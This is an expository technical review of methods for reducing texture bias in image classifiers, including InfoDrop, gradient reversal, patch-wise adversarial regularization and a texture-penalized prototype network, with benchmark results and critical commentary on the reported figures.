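Nobody knows the true probability, so InfoDrop estimates it by comparing the patch with its neighbours. It takes every patch up to *R* positions away in each direction, which makes (2*R* + 1)² patches including the patch itself. Each comparison gives a similarity between 0 and 1, and the similarities add up to a kernel sum *S*:

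$$S(p) = \sum_{p'} e^{-\lVert p-p'\rVert^2/2h^2} \qquad I(p) = -\log S(p) + \text{constant}$$

The squared distance ‖*p* − *p*′‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding values in the two patches, and *h* controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Shi and colleagues used *R* = 3 and *h* = 1 throughout, so each kernel sum has 49 terms.

The chance of dropping an activation then depends on the self-information of the patch it was computed from:

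$$r \propto e^{-I(p)/T} \propto S(p)^{1/T}$$

The temperature *T* controls how strongly InfoDrop favours repetitive patches. Its effect is easiest to see with three patches:

- A uniform patch, such as clear sky, is identical to its 48 neighbours. Every similarity is 1, so *S* = 49.
- A patch on a long straight edge matches the six neighbours along the edge. If its squared distance from the other 42 is 8, each of those adds *e*<sup>−4</sup> ≈ 0.018, and *S* ≈ 7.8.
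- A distinct patch has a squared distance of 8 from all 48 neighbours, so *S* ≈ 1 + 48 × 0.018 ≈ 1.88.

The next table shows how likely InfoDrop is to pick each patch, compared with the distinct one.

| Patch | *S* | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 3 | *T* without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 49 | about 53,000 times | 26 times | 3 times | equal |
| Straight edge | 7.8 | about 110 times | 4.1 times | 1.6 times | equal |
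| Distinct | 1.88 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the temperature *T* grows without limit, all patches become equally likely to be dropped, and InfoDrop becomes ordinary dropout. At low temperatures, it drops almost only the most uniform patches. A straight edge is more likely to be dropped than a corner because it repeats along its own length.

For each channel of a layer's output, InfoDrop draws positions at random with these chances and sets the activations there to zero. It draws with replacement because this runs faster, so it can pick the same position more than once. A setting *r*<sub>0</sub> gives the number of draws as a multiple of the number of positions. With *r*<sub>0</sub> = 1.5 and equal chances, about 78% of the activations would become zero. With unequal chances, more of the draws are repeats, so fewer activations become zero.

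Shi and colleagues found that InfoDrop works best on the input image and the feature maps of the early layers. Patches there are still small pieces of the picture, whereas later features are more abstract and dropping them may remove something the network needs. They checked this with a ResNet-18 trained on sketches and tested on art. Accuracy was 27.3% without InfoDrop and 29.1% with it in the first convolutional layer alone. Accuracy peaked at 31.1% when they added the first residual block, a group of layers with a shortcut connection around it, and fell to about 29% with two or three blocks.

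Shi and colleagues remove InfoDrop before testing because they want a network that ignores texture without it. Removing it changes the statistics of the activations, so they no longer match the averages stored in the batch normalisation layers. To correct this, they finish by fine-tuning the network on clean images with InfoDrop off, an idea they took from Geirhos and colleagues. The network may go back to using texture during this step, since texture is fully available again.

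### Does the network use shape more?

Shi and colleagues tested this by cutting photographs into a grid of square pieces and shuffling them. Shuffling destroys an object's overall shape but leaves the texture inside each piece intact. The photographs came from PACS, a dataset with seven categories, including dogs, guitars and houses. Both networks classified more than 99.8% of the unshuffled photographs correctly.

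| Grid | Ordinary network | With InfoDrop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 99.16% | 95.37% |
| 3 × 3 | 97.60% | 89.03% |
| 4 × 4 | 92.99% | 79.90% |

The ordinary network still recognised 93% of photographs that had been cut into 16 pieces and shuffled, so it relied little on how the pieces were arranged. The InfoDrop network lost about 20 points, which suggests it depended more on shape. But shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and a network that relies on edges may be especially sensitive to them. The test can't separate these two explanations. A cue-conflict test would have been more direct, but Shi and colleagues did not run one.

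They also put InfoDrop into the feature extractor of an AdaIN style-transfer network. The resulting pictures took on the style image's way of drawing edges, but less of its colour and surface pattern. This fits the idea that InfoDrop suppresses texture, though the evidence is a few example pictures.

### Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches

PACS contains the same seven categories in four domains, or kinds of picture: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. It is therefore useful for testing domain generalisation, the ability to classify kinds of picture absent from training. Shi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one domain at a time and tested it on all four. Each cell gives accuracy without InfoDrop, then with it.

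| Trained on | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.88% → 99.82% | 66.21% → 68.70% | 24.15% → 30.67% | 33.60% → 48.36% |
| Art | 96.71% → 96.83% | 96.46% → 96.66% | 59.77% → 61.22% | 56.35% → 57.16% |
| Cartoons | 86.41% → 85.57% | 69.29% → 68.85% | 99.53% → 99.57% | 64.85% → 69.66% |
| Sketches | 32.34% → 44.25% | 27.34% → 31.57% | 43.81% → 50.00% | 99.47% → 99.62% |

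InfoDrop improved accuracy in 10 of the 12 cases where the training and test domains differed. Most of the largest gains involved sketches, which consist almost entirely of outlines. The size of the largest gain, from photographs to sketches, is uncertain because Shi and colleagues report it as 6.09 points in their main results, but the accuracies in their appendix imply 14.76. Accuracy within a domain barely changed, but except in art it was already so close to 100% that there was little room for improvement.

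For networks trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, InfoDrop raised accuracy by 6.2 points on sketches, 2.4 on art, 1.7 on cartoons and 0.1 on photographs. With AlexNet, it averaged 75.7% over the four domains, compared with 73.5% for the best version of a penalty on local prediction.

The comparison with Stylized-ImageNet tests more directly whether style transfer is necessary. Shi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on PACS photographs and tested them on the other three domains. Two of the networks were pretrained on both ordinary and stylized ImageNet, and one of these also had a final round of pretraining on ordinary ImageNet. The InfoDrop network was pretrained only on ordinary ImageNet.

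| Network | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.68% | 34.34% | 36.73% | 48.3% |
| Ordinary and stylized ImageNet | 72.80% | 40.04% | 58.70% | 57.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet | 74.51% | 38.38% | 42.61% | 51.8% |
| InfoDrop | 74.07% | 41.40% | 54.31% | 56.6% |

InfoDrop did nearly as well on average as pretraining on stylized images, without using any. Shi and colleagues suggest that the stylized network did better on sketches because some of the stylized images already look like sketches. The fairer comparison is with the stylized network after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, since that step restored clean accuracy on ImageNet in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. InfoDrop beat the fine-tuned network by almost 12 points on sketches and 3 on cartoons.

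However, InfoDrop was active while the network learned from the PACS photographs. The stylized networks had their special training beforehand and then learned from those photographs in the ordinary way, so they had more opportunity to return to relying on texture.

### Learning new classes from a few examples

Few-shot classification tests whether a network can recognise new classes after seeing only one or five examples of each. Shi and colleagues tested networks on five new classes at a time. Their main baseline was ProtoNet, which averages the features of each class's examples and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. CUB is a dataset of bird species, and mini-ImageNet contains 100 ImageNet classes. Data augmentation here means random cropping, flipping and colour changes.

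| Training and test data | Examples per class | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 5 | 67.13% → 70.94% | 77.64% → 78.18% |
| CUB | 1 | 51.62% → 52.40% | 58.83% → 59.06% |
| mini-ImageNet | 5 | 63.84% → 66.85% | 66.85% → 67.25% |
| mini-ImageNet | 1 | 47.96% → 49.61% | 47.17% → 50.09% |
| mini-ImageNet, then CUB | 5 | 52.71% → 55.06% | 54.62% → 55.09% |
| mini-ImageNet, then CUB | 1 | 39.36% → 37.11% | 35.24% → 37.50% |

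InfoDrop helped in 11 of 12 comparisons. Shi and colleagues note that it helped more with five examples than with one, and infer that shape distinguishes classes less sharply than texture, so the network needs more examples to learn from shape. But InfoDrop helped more with five examples only when augmentation wasn't used. With augmentation, the five-example gains shrink to about half a point each, while two of the three one-example gains are larger than two points. The inference about shape is therefore weak, and augmentation seems to provide part of the same benefit as InfoDrop.

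These experiments include the best check on whether the choice of patches matters. For the last row of the table, with augmentation, Shi and colleagues varied the temperature:

| No dropout | *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 3 | Ordinary dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.24% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 37.89% | 36.21% | 35.54% |

Ordinary dropout added 0.3 points, while InfoDrop at *T* = 1 added almost 2.7. At least in this setting, most of the gain therefore came from dropping repetitive patches rather than from dropout in general.

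### Corruptions and attacks

Shi and colleagues tested InfoDrop on corrupted images using Caltech-256, a collection of 30,607 photographs in 257 categories. Accuracy on the uncorrupted test photographs was 82.98% without InfoDrop and 83.14% with it, a difference of about ten images. They then applied 18 kinds of corruption to the test photographs.

| Group | Change in accuracy with InfoDrop, in points | Average |
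|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian +3.20, shot +3.98, impulse +3.03, speckle +3.35 | +3.39 |
| Blur | Defocus −3.45, motion −3.03, zoom −4.36, Gaussian −1.72 | −3.14 |
| Weather and light | Snow +3.34, frost +2.71, fog +0.33, brightness +0.52 | +1.73 |
| Other | Contrast −1.59, elastic distortion −2.04, pixelation +0.28, JPEG +0.72, spatter +0.48, saturation +0.62 | −0.26 |

Accuracy improved on 12 of the 18 corruptions, but it fell on blur, which cancelled most of the gains and left an average improvement of only 0.35 points over all 18. This pattern makes sense if the network relies more on edges, since blur weakens edges while noise mainly disturbs texture. Shi and colleagues give the corruption severity as level 1, the mildest, in one place and level 5 in another. Level 1 seems more likely, because changing the brightness reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by less than one point.

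The gain on noise may have little to do with shape. Dropout in the first layer trains a network on feature maps with random gaps, which are a kind of noise, and Shi and colleagues did not test ordinary dropout on corrupted images. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that, among networks trained with various image augmentations, those with more shape bias were usually more accurate on changes of style but less accurate on noise. Mummadi, Subramaniam and Hutmacher (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, similarly attribute the robustness from stylized training to the variety of styles in the training images and regard the increased shape bias as a by-product.

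Shi and colleagues also tested attacks on CIFAR-10 that search for harmful pixel changes in 20 small steps. Each limit below is the most any pixel may change, on the 0–255 brightness scale. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains the network on attacked images.

| Training | No attack | Limit of 1 | Limit of 2 | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57% | 55.26% | 7.99% | 0.01% |
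| InfoDrop | 94.08% | 59.35% | 12.41% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial | 86.62% | 82.03% | 77.44% | 42.05% |
| Adversarial with InfoDrop | 86.50% | 82.06% | 77.41% | 43.19% |

InfoDrop alone raised accuracy by about four points under the two weaker attacks and by practically nothing under the strongest. It lowered clean accuracy by half a point, compared with eight points for adversarial training, but it is no substitute for adversarial training. Adding InfoDrop to adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.1 points under the strongest attack and made no real difference elsewhere.

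### What InfoDrop actually drops

Self-information measures repetition, which is not quite the same as texture. A plain wall repeats more exactly than any fur, so InfoDrop drops flat regions before it drops texture. It also keeps distinctive texture. In Shi and colleagues' example, self-information highlights a cat's stripes along with its eyes and outline but suppresses its hair. The stripes are texture too, and they are a good clue that the animal is a tabby.

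Irregular texture may also survive, because the formula compares patches value by value. Two neighbouring patches of gravel look alike to a person, but their stones do not line up, so the distance between them can be large. The formula is more likely to detect faint texture or a pattern that repeats within a few positions.

Low temperatures make this problem worse. Shi and colleagues set *T* to 0.03 for networks trained on PACS photographs. At that temperature, a patch with a kernel sum of 49 is about 17 times as likely to be picked as one with a sum of 45, even though both are highly repetitive. InfoDrop would then remove mostly blank areas and leave most visible fur in place. Some of the improvement on PACS may therefore come from ignoring plain backgrounds rather than texture.

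The right temperature depends on the task. Shi and colleagues used 0.03 for training on photographs, 0.01 for art and cartoons, and 1.0 for sketches. They used 0.3 for corrupted Caltech-256 images and 0.5 for few-shot learning. Anyone applying InfoDrop to a new dataset would have to search for *T* and *r*<sub>0</sub> again.

To find out how much shape bias is best, Shi and colleagues also trained networks on PACS photographs at different temperatures *T*. They used each network's error on photographs cut into nine shuffled pieces as an indicator of its shape bias. As this error increased, accuracy on art, cartoons and sketches first rose and then fell, peaking at a different error for each. Too much shape bias thus seems to hurt even on pictures whose texture differs from the training images. They conclude that ordinary CNNs rely too much on texture, but that a network still needs some of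 it.

The temperature affects how many activations are removed as well as the shape bias. At a low temperature, many of the draws fall on the same few positions, while at a high temperature they spread out and remove more activations. The drop in accuracy could therefore come partly from losing too much information of every kind. This is less of a problem for the few-shot comparison above because it used *r*<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, which removes at most about a tenth of the activations.

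### InfoDrop on full ImageNet

Shi and colleagues did not report accuracy on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) provided that measurement in *BiasBed*, training ResNet-50s with several methods for reducing texture bias, up to ten times each. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on four test sets that favour shape. For cue-conflict images, the correct answer is the shape class.

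| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Cue-conflict | Silhouettes | Edge drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 22.2% | 47.3% | 22.6% | 56.0% |
| InfoDrop | 73.3% | 22.8% | 47.8% | 19.0% | 56.7% |
| Split shape and texture label | 74.4% | 28.9% | 48.7% | 30.8% | 60.5% |
| Stylized images only | 55.9% | 53.7% | 46.9% | 58.4% | 70.2% |

InfoDrop made almost no difference compared with ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was half a point lower, a small but probably real drop, since runs varied by only about 0.2 points. It classified 0.6 points more of the cue-conflict images by shape, which is within the range of chance. It did worse on edge drawings, but those results varied by three or four points between runs. Li and colleagues' split label again improved both clean accuracy and the use of shape.

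Kalischek and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between InfoDrop and ordinary training. But their test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and compares the average ranks, is strict with so few datasets. It also showed no significant difference between ordinary training and training on stylized images, despite a gap of more than 30 points on cue-conflict images. The nearly identical averages for InfoDrop and ordinary training are better evidence that InfoDrop had little effect than the test result.

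InfoDrop might still help at other settings, because the best temperature varies so much. The ordinary network in this experiment was also somewhat weaker than the usual ResNet-50, which reaches about 76%. But the experiment is the only one of these tests with both ImageNet's full range of classes and repeated runs, and it gives little reason to prefer InfoDrop to style transfer. InfoDrop avoids the large loss of clean accuracy that comes from training only on stylized images, but at this scale it leaves the network about as reliant on texture as before.

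The same experiments show why small gains on unusual pictures need to be confirmed with repeated runs. Accuracy on such pictures varied widely from one epoch to the next, even after training had settled. When Kalischek and colleagues tested the InfoDrop networks on edge drawings, accuracy was 19.0% at the epoch that did best on ordinary validation photographs and 31.7% at the epoch that did best on the edge drawings themselves. That gap is larger than nearly all the gains Shi and colleagues reported on PACS.

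### Later dropout methods

Later work has mostly treated InfoDrop as a baseline to outperform. In *PLACE dropout*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2021) switch off whole channels at random instead of searching for repetitive patches. At each training step they do this in one randomly chosen layer out of several, gradually increasing the share of channels switched off to a third. On PACS, a ResNet-18 trained on three domains and tested on the fourth averaged 84.5% accuracy with this method, compared with 82.3% for InfoDrop, which they call "I-Drop".

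Guo and colleagues' ordinary baseline averaged 81.6%, about two points higher than Shi and colleagues' 79.7%. Against this stronger baseline, InfoDrop's advantage falls from 2.6 points to 0.7. Guo and colleagues then built an even stronger baseline, which randomly alters the training images and swaps feature statistics between them. Adding InfoDrop to it lowered accuracy, while adding PLACE dropout raised accuracy from 84.9% to 86.3%. Guo and colleagues suggest that regions with little self-information may still contain something the network needs. The PLACE result shows that dropout can improve performance on new kinds of picture without distinguishing texture from shape.

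*DomainDrop* (2023) also drops channels, but it selects those most sensitive to differences between domains. In one example, an ordinary network focused on a dog's spots and misclassified the dog, while the network trained with DomainDrop focused on the face. DomainDrop needs training images from several domains to identify the sensitive channels, whereas InfoDrop needs images from only one.

Nobody appears to have published a version of InfoDrop for vision transformers. A related method, *PatchDropout*, removes patches at random, mainly to save memory and computation. AttMask, from *What to Hide from Your Students* (2022), is used in training without labels and by default hides the patches that receive the most attention. This is nearly the reverse of InfoDrop, which removes the patches it rates as least informative. InfoDrop's formula might not work well in a transformer without changes,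 because patches 16 pixels wide will seldom match their neighbours value by value unless they are almost blank.

Uses of InfoDrop from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, partly because some papers use the same name for an unrelated method that Achille and Soatto introduced in *Information Dropout* (2016) and published in a journal in 2018. According to Duong's lecture slides on the paper, that method adds noise to a network's internal representation so that the representation keeps what is needed to predict the label and discards other information about the input. It does not compare neighbouring patches or try to separate texture from shape.

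## Can a side classifier teach a network to ignore local patterns?

InfoDrop uses a fixed formula for repetition to choose which patches to suppress, whether or not those patches help the network predict the class. Gradient reversal replaces the formula with a small side classifier that learns to predict something from the network's features. The network, in turn, learns to make its features useless for that prediction.

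Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) devised the technique for a different problem in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They had labelled images from one domain, such as computer-generated pictures, and wanted a network that would also work on another, such as photographs, where they had only unlabelled images.

### How gradient reversal works

Ganin and Lempitsky's network has three parts. The first layers turn an image into features, a label classifier predicts the object's class from those features, and a side classifier predicts the domain. Each classifier trains in the ordinary way, to lower its own loss. The feature layers train to lower the label loss and raise the side loss, so each of their weights θ changes as follows:

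$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{side}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

Here μ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. The minus sign in front of λ reverses the side classifier's gradient. Ganin and Lempitsky implement this reversal by placing a layer with no weights between the features and the side classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back.

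When both classifiers use the same feature, a large λ can remove something the network needs. Suppose the gradient for one weight is 0.2 from the label loss and 0.5 from the side loss, so lowering the weight would help both classifiers. With λ = 0.1, the combined gradient is 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the weight still falls. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the weight rises, even though this makes the class prediction worse.

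Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, justify the method with an existing theorem. Under this theorem, the error on the new domain can't exceed the sum of several terms. These include the error on the old domain and a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart, which gradient reversal lowers. Another term depends on the lowest combined error any single classifier could reach on the two domains. If that error is large, hiding the domain does not guarantee good results.

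### Hiding whether an image is stylized

Gradient reversal can reduce texture reliance if ordinary photographs are treated as one domain and their style-transferred copies as the other. The copies keep the shapes but change the textures, so features that don't reveal the version should depend less on texture. *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (Brochu, 2019) tested this with ResNet-34s pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares ordinary training with training on a mixture of ordinary and stylized images, with and without gradient reversal. Accuracy is top-5 for dog breeds and food.

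| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean, mixed | Clean, mixed with reversal | Stylized accuracy, mixed | Stylized, mixed with reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 99.94% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.76% | 99.70% |
| Dogs and cats | 99.15% | 99.07% | 98.95% | 96.44% | 96.10% |
| Dog breeds | 94.58% | 92.63% | 93.85% | 75.70% | 77.62% |
| Food | 92.90% | 89.73% | 90.36% | 73.31% | 73.87% |

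Most of the gain came from the stylized images. On food, accuracy on stylized pictures was 18.2% after ordinary training. The mixture added 55 points, and gradient reversal added another 0.6. Reversal also recovered some of the clean accuracy lost by training on the mixture, 1.2 points on dog breeds and 0.6 on food, but both networks remained below ordinary training. The dog-breed test set has only about 2,000 photographs, so 1.2 points is about 25 of them.

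Kashyap, Aithal and colleagues (2022) used a similar method in *Towards Domain Adversarial Methods to Mitigate Texture Bias*, with edge maps as well as stylized images as the low-texture domain. They report higher test accuracy than with ordinary training on three subsets of ImageNet, and high accuracy on ImageNet-R and another test set of unfamiliar images. But their method adds both gradient reversal and new images to ordinary training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Brochu's results suggest that the added images may matter more.

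### A label classifier at every position

Patch-wise Adversarial Regularization (PAR) needs no stylized images. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) train the side classifier to predict the object's class from only the features at a single position in an early layer. If it succeeds, a small patch of the image is enough to identify the class. PAR then trains the early layers to make the patch less informative, so that the network has to combine information from several places.

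Call the early layers *g*, the rest of the network *f* and the side classifier *h*. For an image *x* with label *y*, *g*(*x*)<sub>*p*</sub> is the list of channel values at position *p*, *N* is the number of positions and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The two objectives, averaged over the training images, are

$$\min_{g,\,f}\;\; \ell\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\ell\big(h(g(x)_p),\,y\big)$$

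$$\min_{h}\;\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\ell\big(h(g(x)_p),\,y\big)$$

The first objective trains the main network to classify the whole image correctly while making the side classifier's predictions worse. The second trains the side classifier to predict the class as well as it can. Dividing by *N* keeps the penalty on the same scale as the main loss, however many positions the layer has.

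A 1×1 convolution applies the side classifier at every position at once. Each kernel computes one class's score from the channel values at one position. All positions share the same weights, because a pattern that reveals the class can appear anywhere in an image. AlexNet's first layer has 96 channels, so a side classifier on that layer needs only 97,000 weights and biases for 1,000 classes.

Wang and colleagues also tried three variants:

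- PAR-M replaces the single-layer side classifier with a three-layer network.
- PAR-B uses a 3×3 convolution, so each prediction draws on nine neighbouring positions.
- PAR-H applies the penalty to the second layer, where each position depends on a larger patch.

In all of them, the network trains normally until it stops improving or for a set number of epochs, and then trains with the penalty. Wang and colleagues found this important for networks such as AlexNet and ResNet. In their ImageNet experiment, setting λ = 1 made performance deteriorate within the first epochs unless the learning rate was much smaller.

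### What PAR changes

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet-50 with about 92% accuracy on clean images. Wang and colleagues trained it normally for 250 epochs and then with PAR for another 150, and they also trained the competing methods for 400 epochs. They tested the networks on images with altered colours or textures. The table includes Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial network, which had an advantage because it was trained on the altered test images, without their labels.

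| Alteration | Ordinary | Domain-adversarial | PAR | PAR-M | PAR-B | PAR-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 87.7% | 87.3% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 86.9% |
| Negative colours | 62.8% | 64.3% | 66.2% | 67.6% | 65.3% | 62.7% |
| Random filter | 43.0% | 33.4% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| Radial filter | 62.4% | 63.3% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Average | 63.9% | 62.0% | 66.3% | 66.5% | 64.2% | 62.9% |

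PAR raised the average by 2.4 points, mostly because of gains on negative colours and the random filter. A stronger side classifier made almost no difference, and applying the penalty to the second layer lowered the average below that of ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy only in words. In their appendix, they plot accuracy during training and note a "small jitter" when the penalty begins, after which accuracy on the original images "is not greatly impacted". They add in their conclusion that PAR may lower accuracy on ordinary images when local patterns do predict the class. Their description could fit a loss of half a percentage point, which would matter in a comparison with Li and colleagues' split labels.

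The appendix also reports that the side classifier still named the right class from a single position about 15% of the time after PAR, compared with about 20% before it and 10% by chance. Many weak clues can add up to a strong one, as BagNets show by averaging scores from separate patches. A network that combines hundreds of slightly informative positions may therefore still recognise a texture.

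On PACS, Wang and colleagues trained an AlexNet on three domains and tested it on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.0% for the ordinary network, 71.3% for PAR and 72.1% for PAR-H, with the largest gain on sketches. But the 67.0% figure came from an earlier publication by other researchers, and Wang and colleagues give PAR's improvement as 2% in their text.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) later found smaller gains when they reran the PACS experiment in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*. With Wang and colleagues' baseline, accuracy was 70.2% without PAR and 71.1% with it. With Xu and colleagues' own baseline, adding PAR raised average accuracy over five runs from 66.6% to 66.7%. Most of the apparent gain on PACS thus seems to come from the choice of baseline.

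### PAR and Stylized-ImageNet on sketches

Wang and colleagues created ImageNet-Sketch to test PAR on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They searched Google for black-and-white images with queries such as "sketch of" followed by the class name, then removed unsuitable results by hand. They kept 50 pictures per class, adding flipped or rotated copies where they had too few. They then fine-tuned a pretrained AlexNet with PAR for five epochs on ordinary ImageNet. Accuracy on the sketches rose from 12.0% to 13.1%.

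That one-point gain is the net result of larger changes in both directions. PAR correctly classified 1,617 sketches that the original AlexNet got wrong, and misclassified 1,098 that AlexNet got right. The baseline also appears to have had no extra epochs of ordinary training, and such training could have changed some of these predictions even without PAR's penalty. A single one-point gain is weak evidence, given the fluctuations that Kalischek and colleagues found on such pictures.

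Xu and colleagues compared PAR with Stylized-ImageNet and their own method, random convolutions, which filters training images with newly drawn random weights. The filtering changes colours and fine texture but preserves shapes larger than the filter. One version leaves half of the training images unaltered, and the other trains the network on blends of the original and filtered images.

| Training of AlexNet | Starting point | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
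|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Wang and colleagues | – | 12.04% |
| PAR | Pretrained network | 13.06% |
| Ordinary, Xu and colleagues | From scratch | 10.28% |
| Random convolutions | From scratch | 18.09% |
| Random convolutions, blended | From scratch | 16.91% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Pretrained network | 17.62% |

Stylized-ImageNet training scored 4.6 points higher than PAR on sketches. The baselines differ by 1.8 points, so the comparison is inexact, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. The comparison also covers only sketches. Training on stylized images alone lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by almost 16 points, and it may have lowered AlexNet's by a similar amount. Random convolutions, which don't require style transfer, matched Stylized-ImageNet on sketches and raised AlexNet's shape-bias score from 25% to 48%, or to 55% with blending. Wang and colleagues did not measure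 PAR's shape-bias score.

### Is a locally predictive pattern the same as texture?

PAR penalises anything in a small patch that helps predict the class, which includes colour, background and small pieces of outline as well as texture. Wang and colleagues motivate the method with an example about background. People usually photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a patch of water is a clue to the animal. Colour may explain part of the gain on PACS sketches, because sketches lack colour and the other three PACS domains have it.

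Some of the mistakes PAR corrected on ImageNet-Sketch involve local shape. The original AlexNet classified an Afghan hound as a mop, which was probably a texture mistake caused by the fur. But it also classified a stethoscope as a hook and a tricycle as a safety pin. Wang and colleagues suggest that the curve of the stethoscope looks like a hook and that part of the tricycle's frame looks like a safety pin. PAR seems to reduce such shape mistakes by making the network take in more of the object.

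PAR can also miss textures that are larger than its patches. Each position in AlexNet's first layer depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, and the stripes of a zebra in close-up may be wider than that. The network would have to combine several patches to recognise them, which PAR does not prevent. PAR-H covers patches 51 pixels wide in AlexNet's second layer, but patches of that size also contain more local shape.

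How much this mixture matters depends on which cues networks use in ordinary photographs, and researchers disagree about that. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects. They conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. If so, PAR would penalise the cue that the network depends on most.

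However, shuffling may simply damage images more than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They measured how well simple hand-designed image features separated the categories before and after each alteration. They then compared blur with a smooth spatial distortion at settings that reduced this separation by similar amounts. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture.

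Even this result doesn't show that local clues are mostly texture, because blur also damages edges. At a typical setting in Jiang and colleagues' study, blur removed about 60% of the local variation in brightness, one of their measures of texture. It also reduced how well the edges matched those in the original images, to 79% on one measure and 57% on another. PAR is best described as a penalty on all local evidence, including texture.

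### The Texture-Penalized Prototype Network

A more recent method tries to target fine surface detail. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) leave each training image unchanged, blur it, add speckle noise or alter its colours at random. A side classifier predicts which of the four versions the network received, and gradient reversal trains the network to make this prediction harder. The side classifier takes the output of the last convolutional stage of a pretrained ResNet-50, averaged over all positions, whereas PAR's side classifier takes each position of an early layer separately.

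The main classifier uses prototypes, learned lists of numbers that each represent a typical part or view of a class. It works in four steps:

1. A 1×1 convolution reduces the features at each position to 64 numbers.
2. The network measures the similarity between each position and each prototype by the angle between the two lists, ignoring their lengths. Each class has five prototypes.
3. For each prototype, it averages the most similar half of the positions, which should leave out much of the background.
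4. A final layer turns these averages into class scores. At the start of training, it gives a weight of 1 to a class's own prototypes and −0.1 to all others.

The combined loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{pull}} + 0.75\,L_{\text{diversity}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{side}}$$

*L*<sub>class</sub> is the usual cross-entropy. *L*<sub>pull</sub> draws the image's features towards the best-matching prototype of the correct class and away from prototypes of other classes. *L*<sub>diversity</sub> penalises similarity between prototypes of the same class, so that the five do not all learn the same thing. *L*<sub>side</sub> is the side classifier's loss, whose gradient changes sign before it reaches the ResNet. As in PAR, the penalty starts late in training, after the prototypes have trained for ten epochs with the ResNet's weights fixed. The whole network then trains for up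 to 30 epochs as λ rises from 0 to 1.

Anilkumar Girija and colleagues trained their networks on 20,000 photographs in ten broad classes, such as airplane, bear and bottle. Averaged over five runs, clean accuracy was 99.06% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 98.16% for the prototype network. The task is so easy that this drop of 0.9 points, which the researchers call minimal, nearly doubled the errors, from about 15 of the 1,600 test photographs to about 29. We can infer little from this about how much accuracy the prototype network would lose on 1,000 classes, many of which differ mainly in texture.

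### Fewer texture answers, but not as many more shape answers

The cue-conflict test used the 450 standard images whose shape and texture both belong to the ten classes. The last two columns are calculated from the shares of shape and texture answers that Anilkumar Girija and colleagues report. VGG-16 and the vision transformer were pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their results are less comparable with the rest.

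| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 55.1% | 25.8% | 26% |
| ResNet-50 with side classifier | 19.1% | 48.2% | 32.7% | 28% |
| Prototypes without side classifier | 16.2% | 62.8% | 21.0% | 21% |
| Full prototype network | 29.8% | 29.7% | 40.5% | 50% |
| VGG-16 | 8.2% | 76.0% | 15.8% | 10% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 33.8% | 39.8% | 26.4% | 46% |

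The shape-bias score nearly doubled, from 26% to 50%, but this overstates how much better the network became at recognising shape. Shape answers rose by only 11 points, while texture answers fell by 25. The other 14 or 15 points went to classes that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and the score excludes those answers. The vision transformer scored lower than the full prototype network but gave more shape answers.

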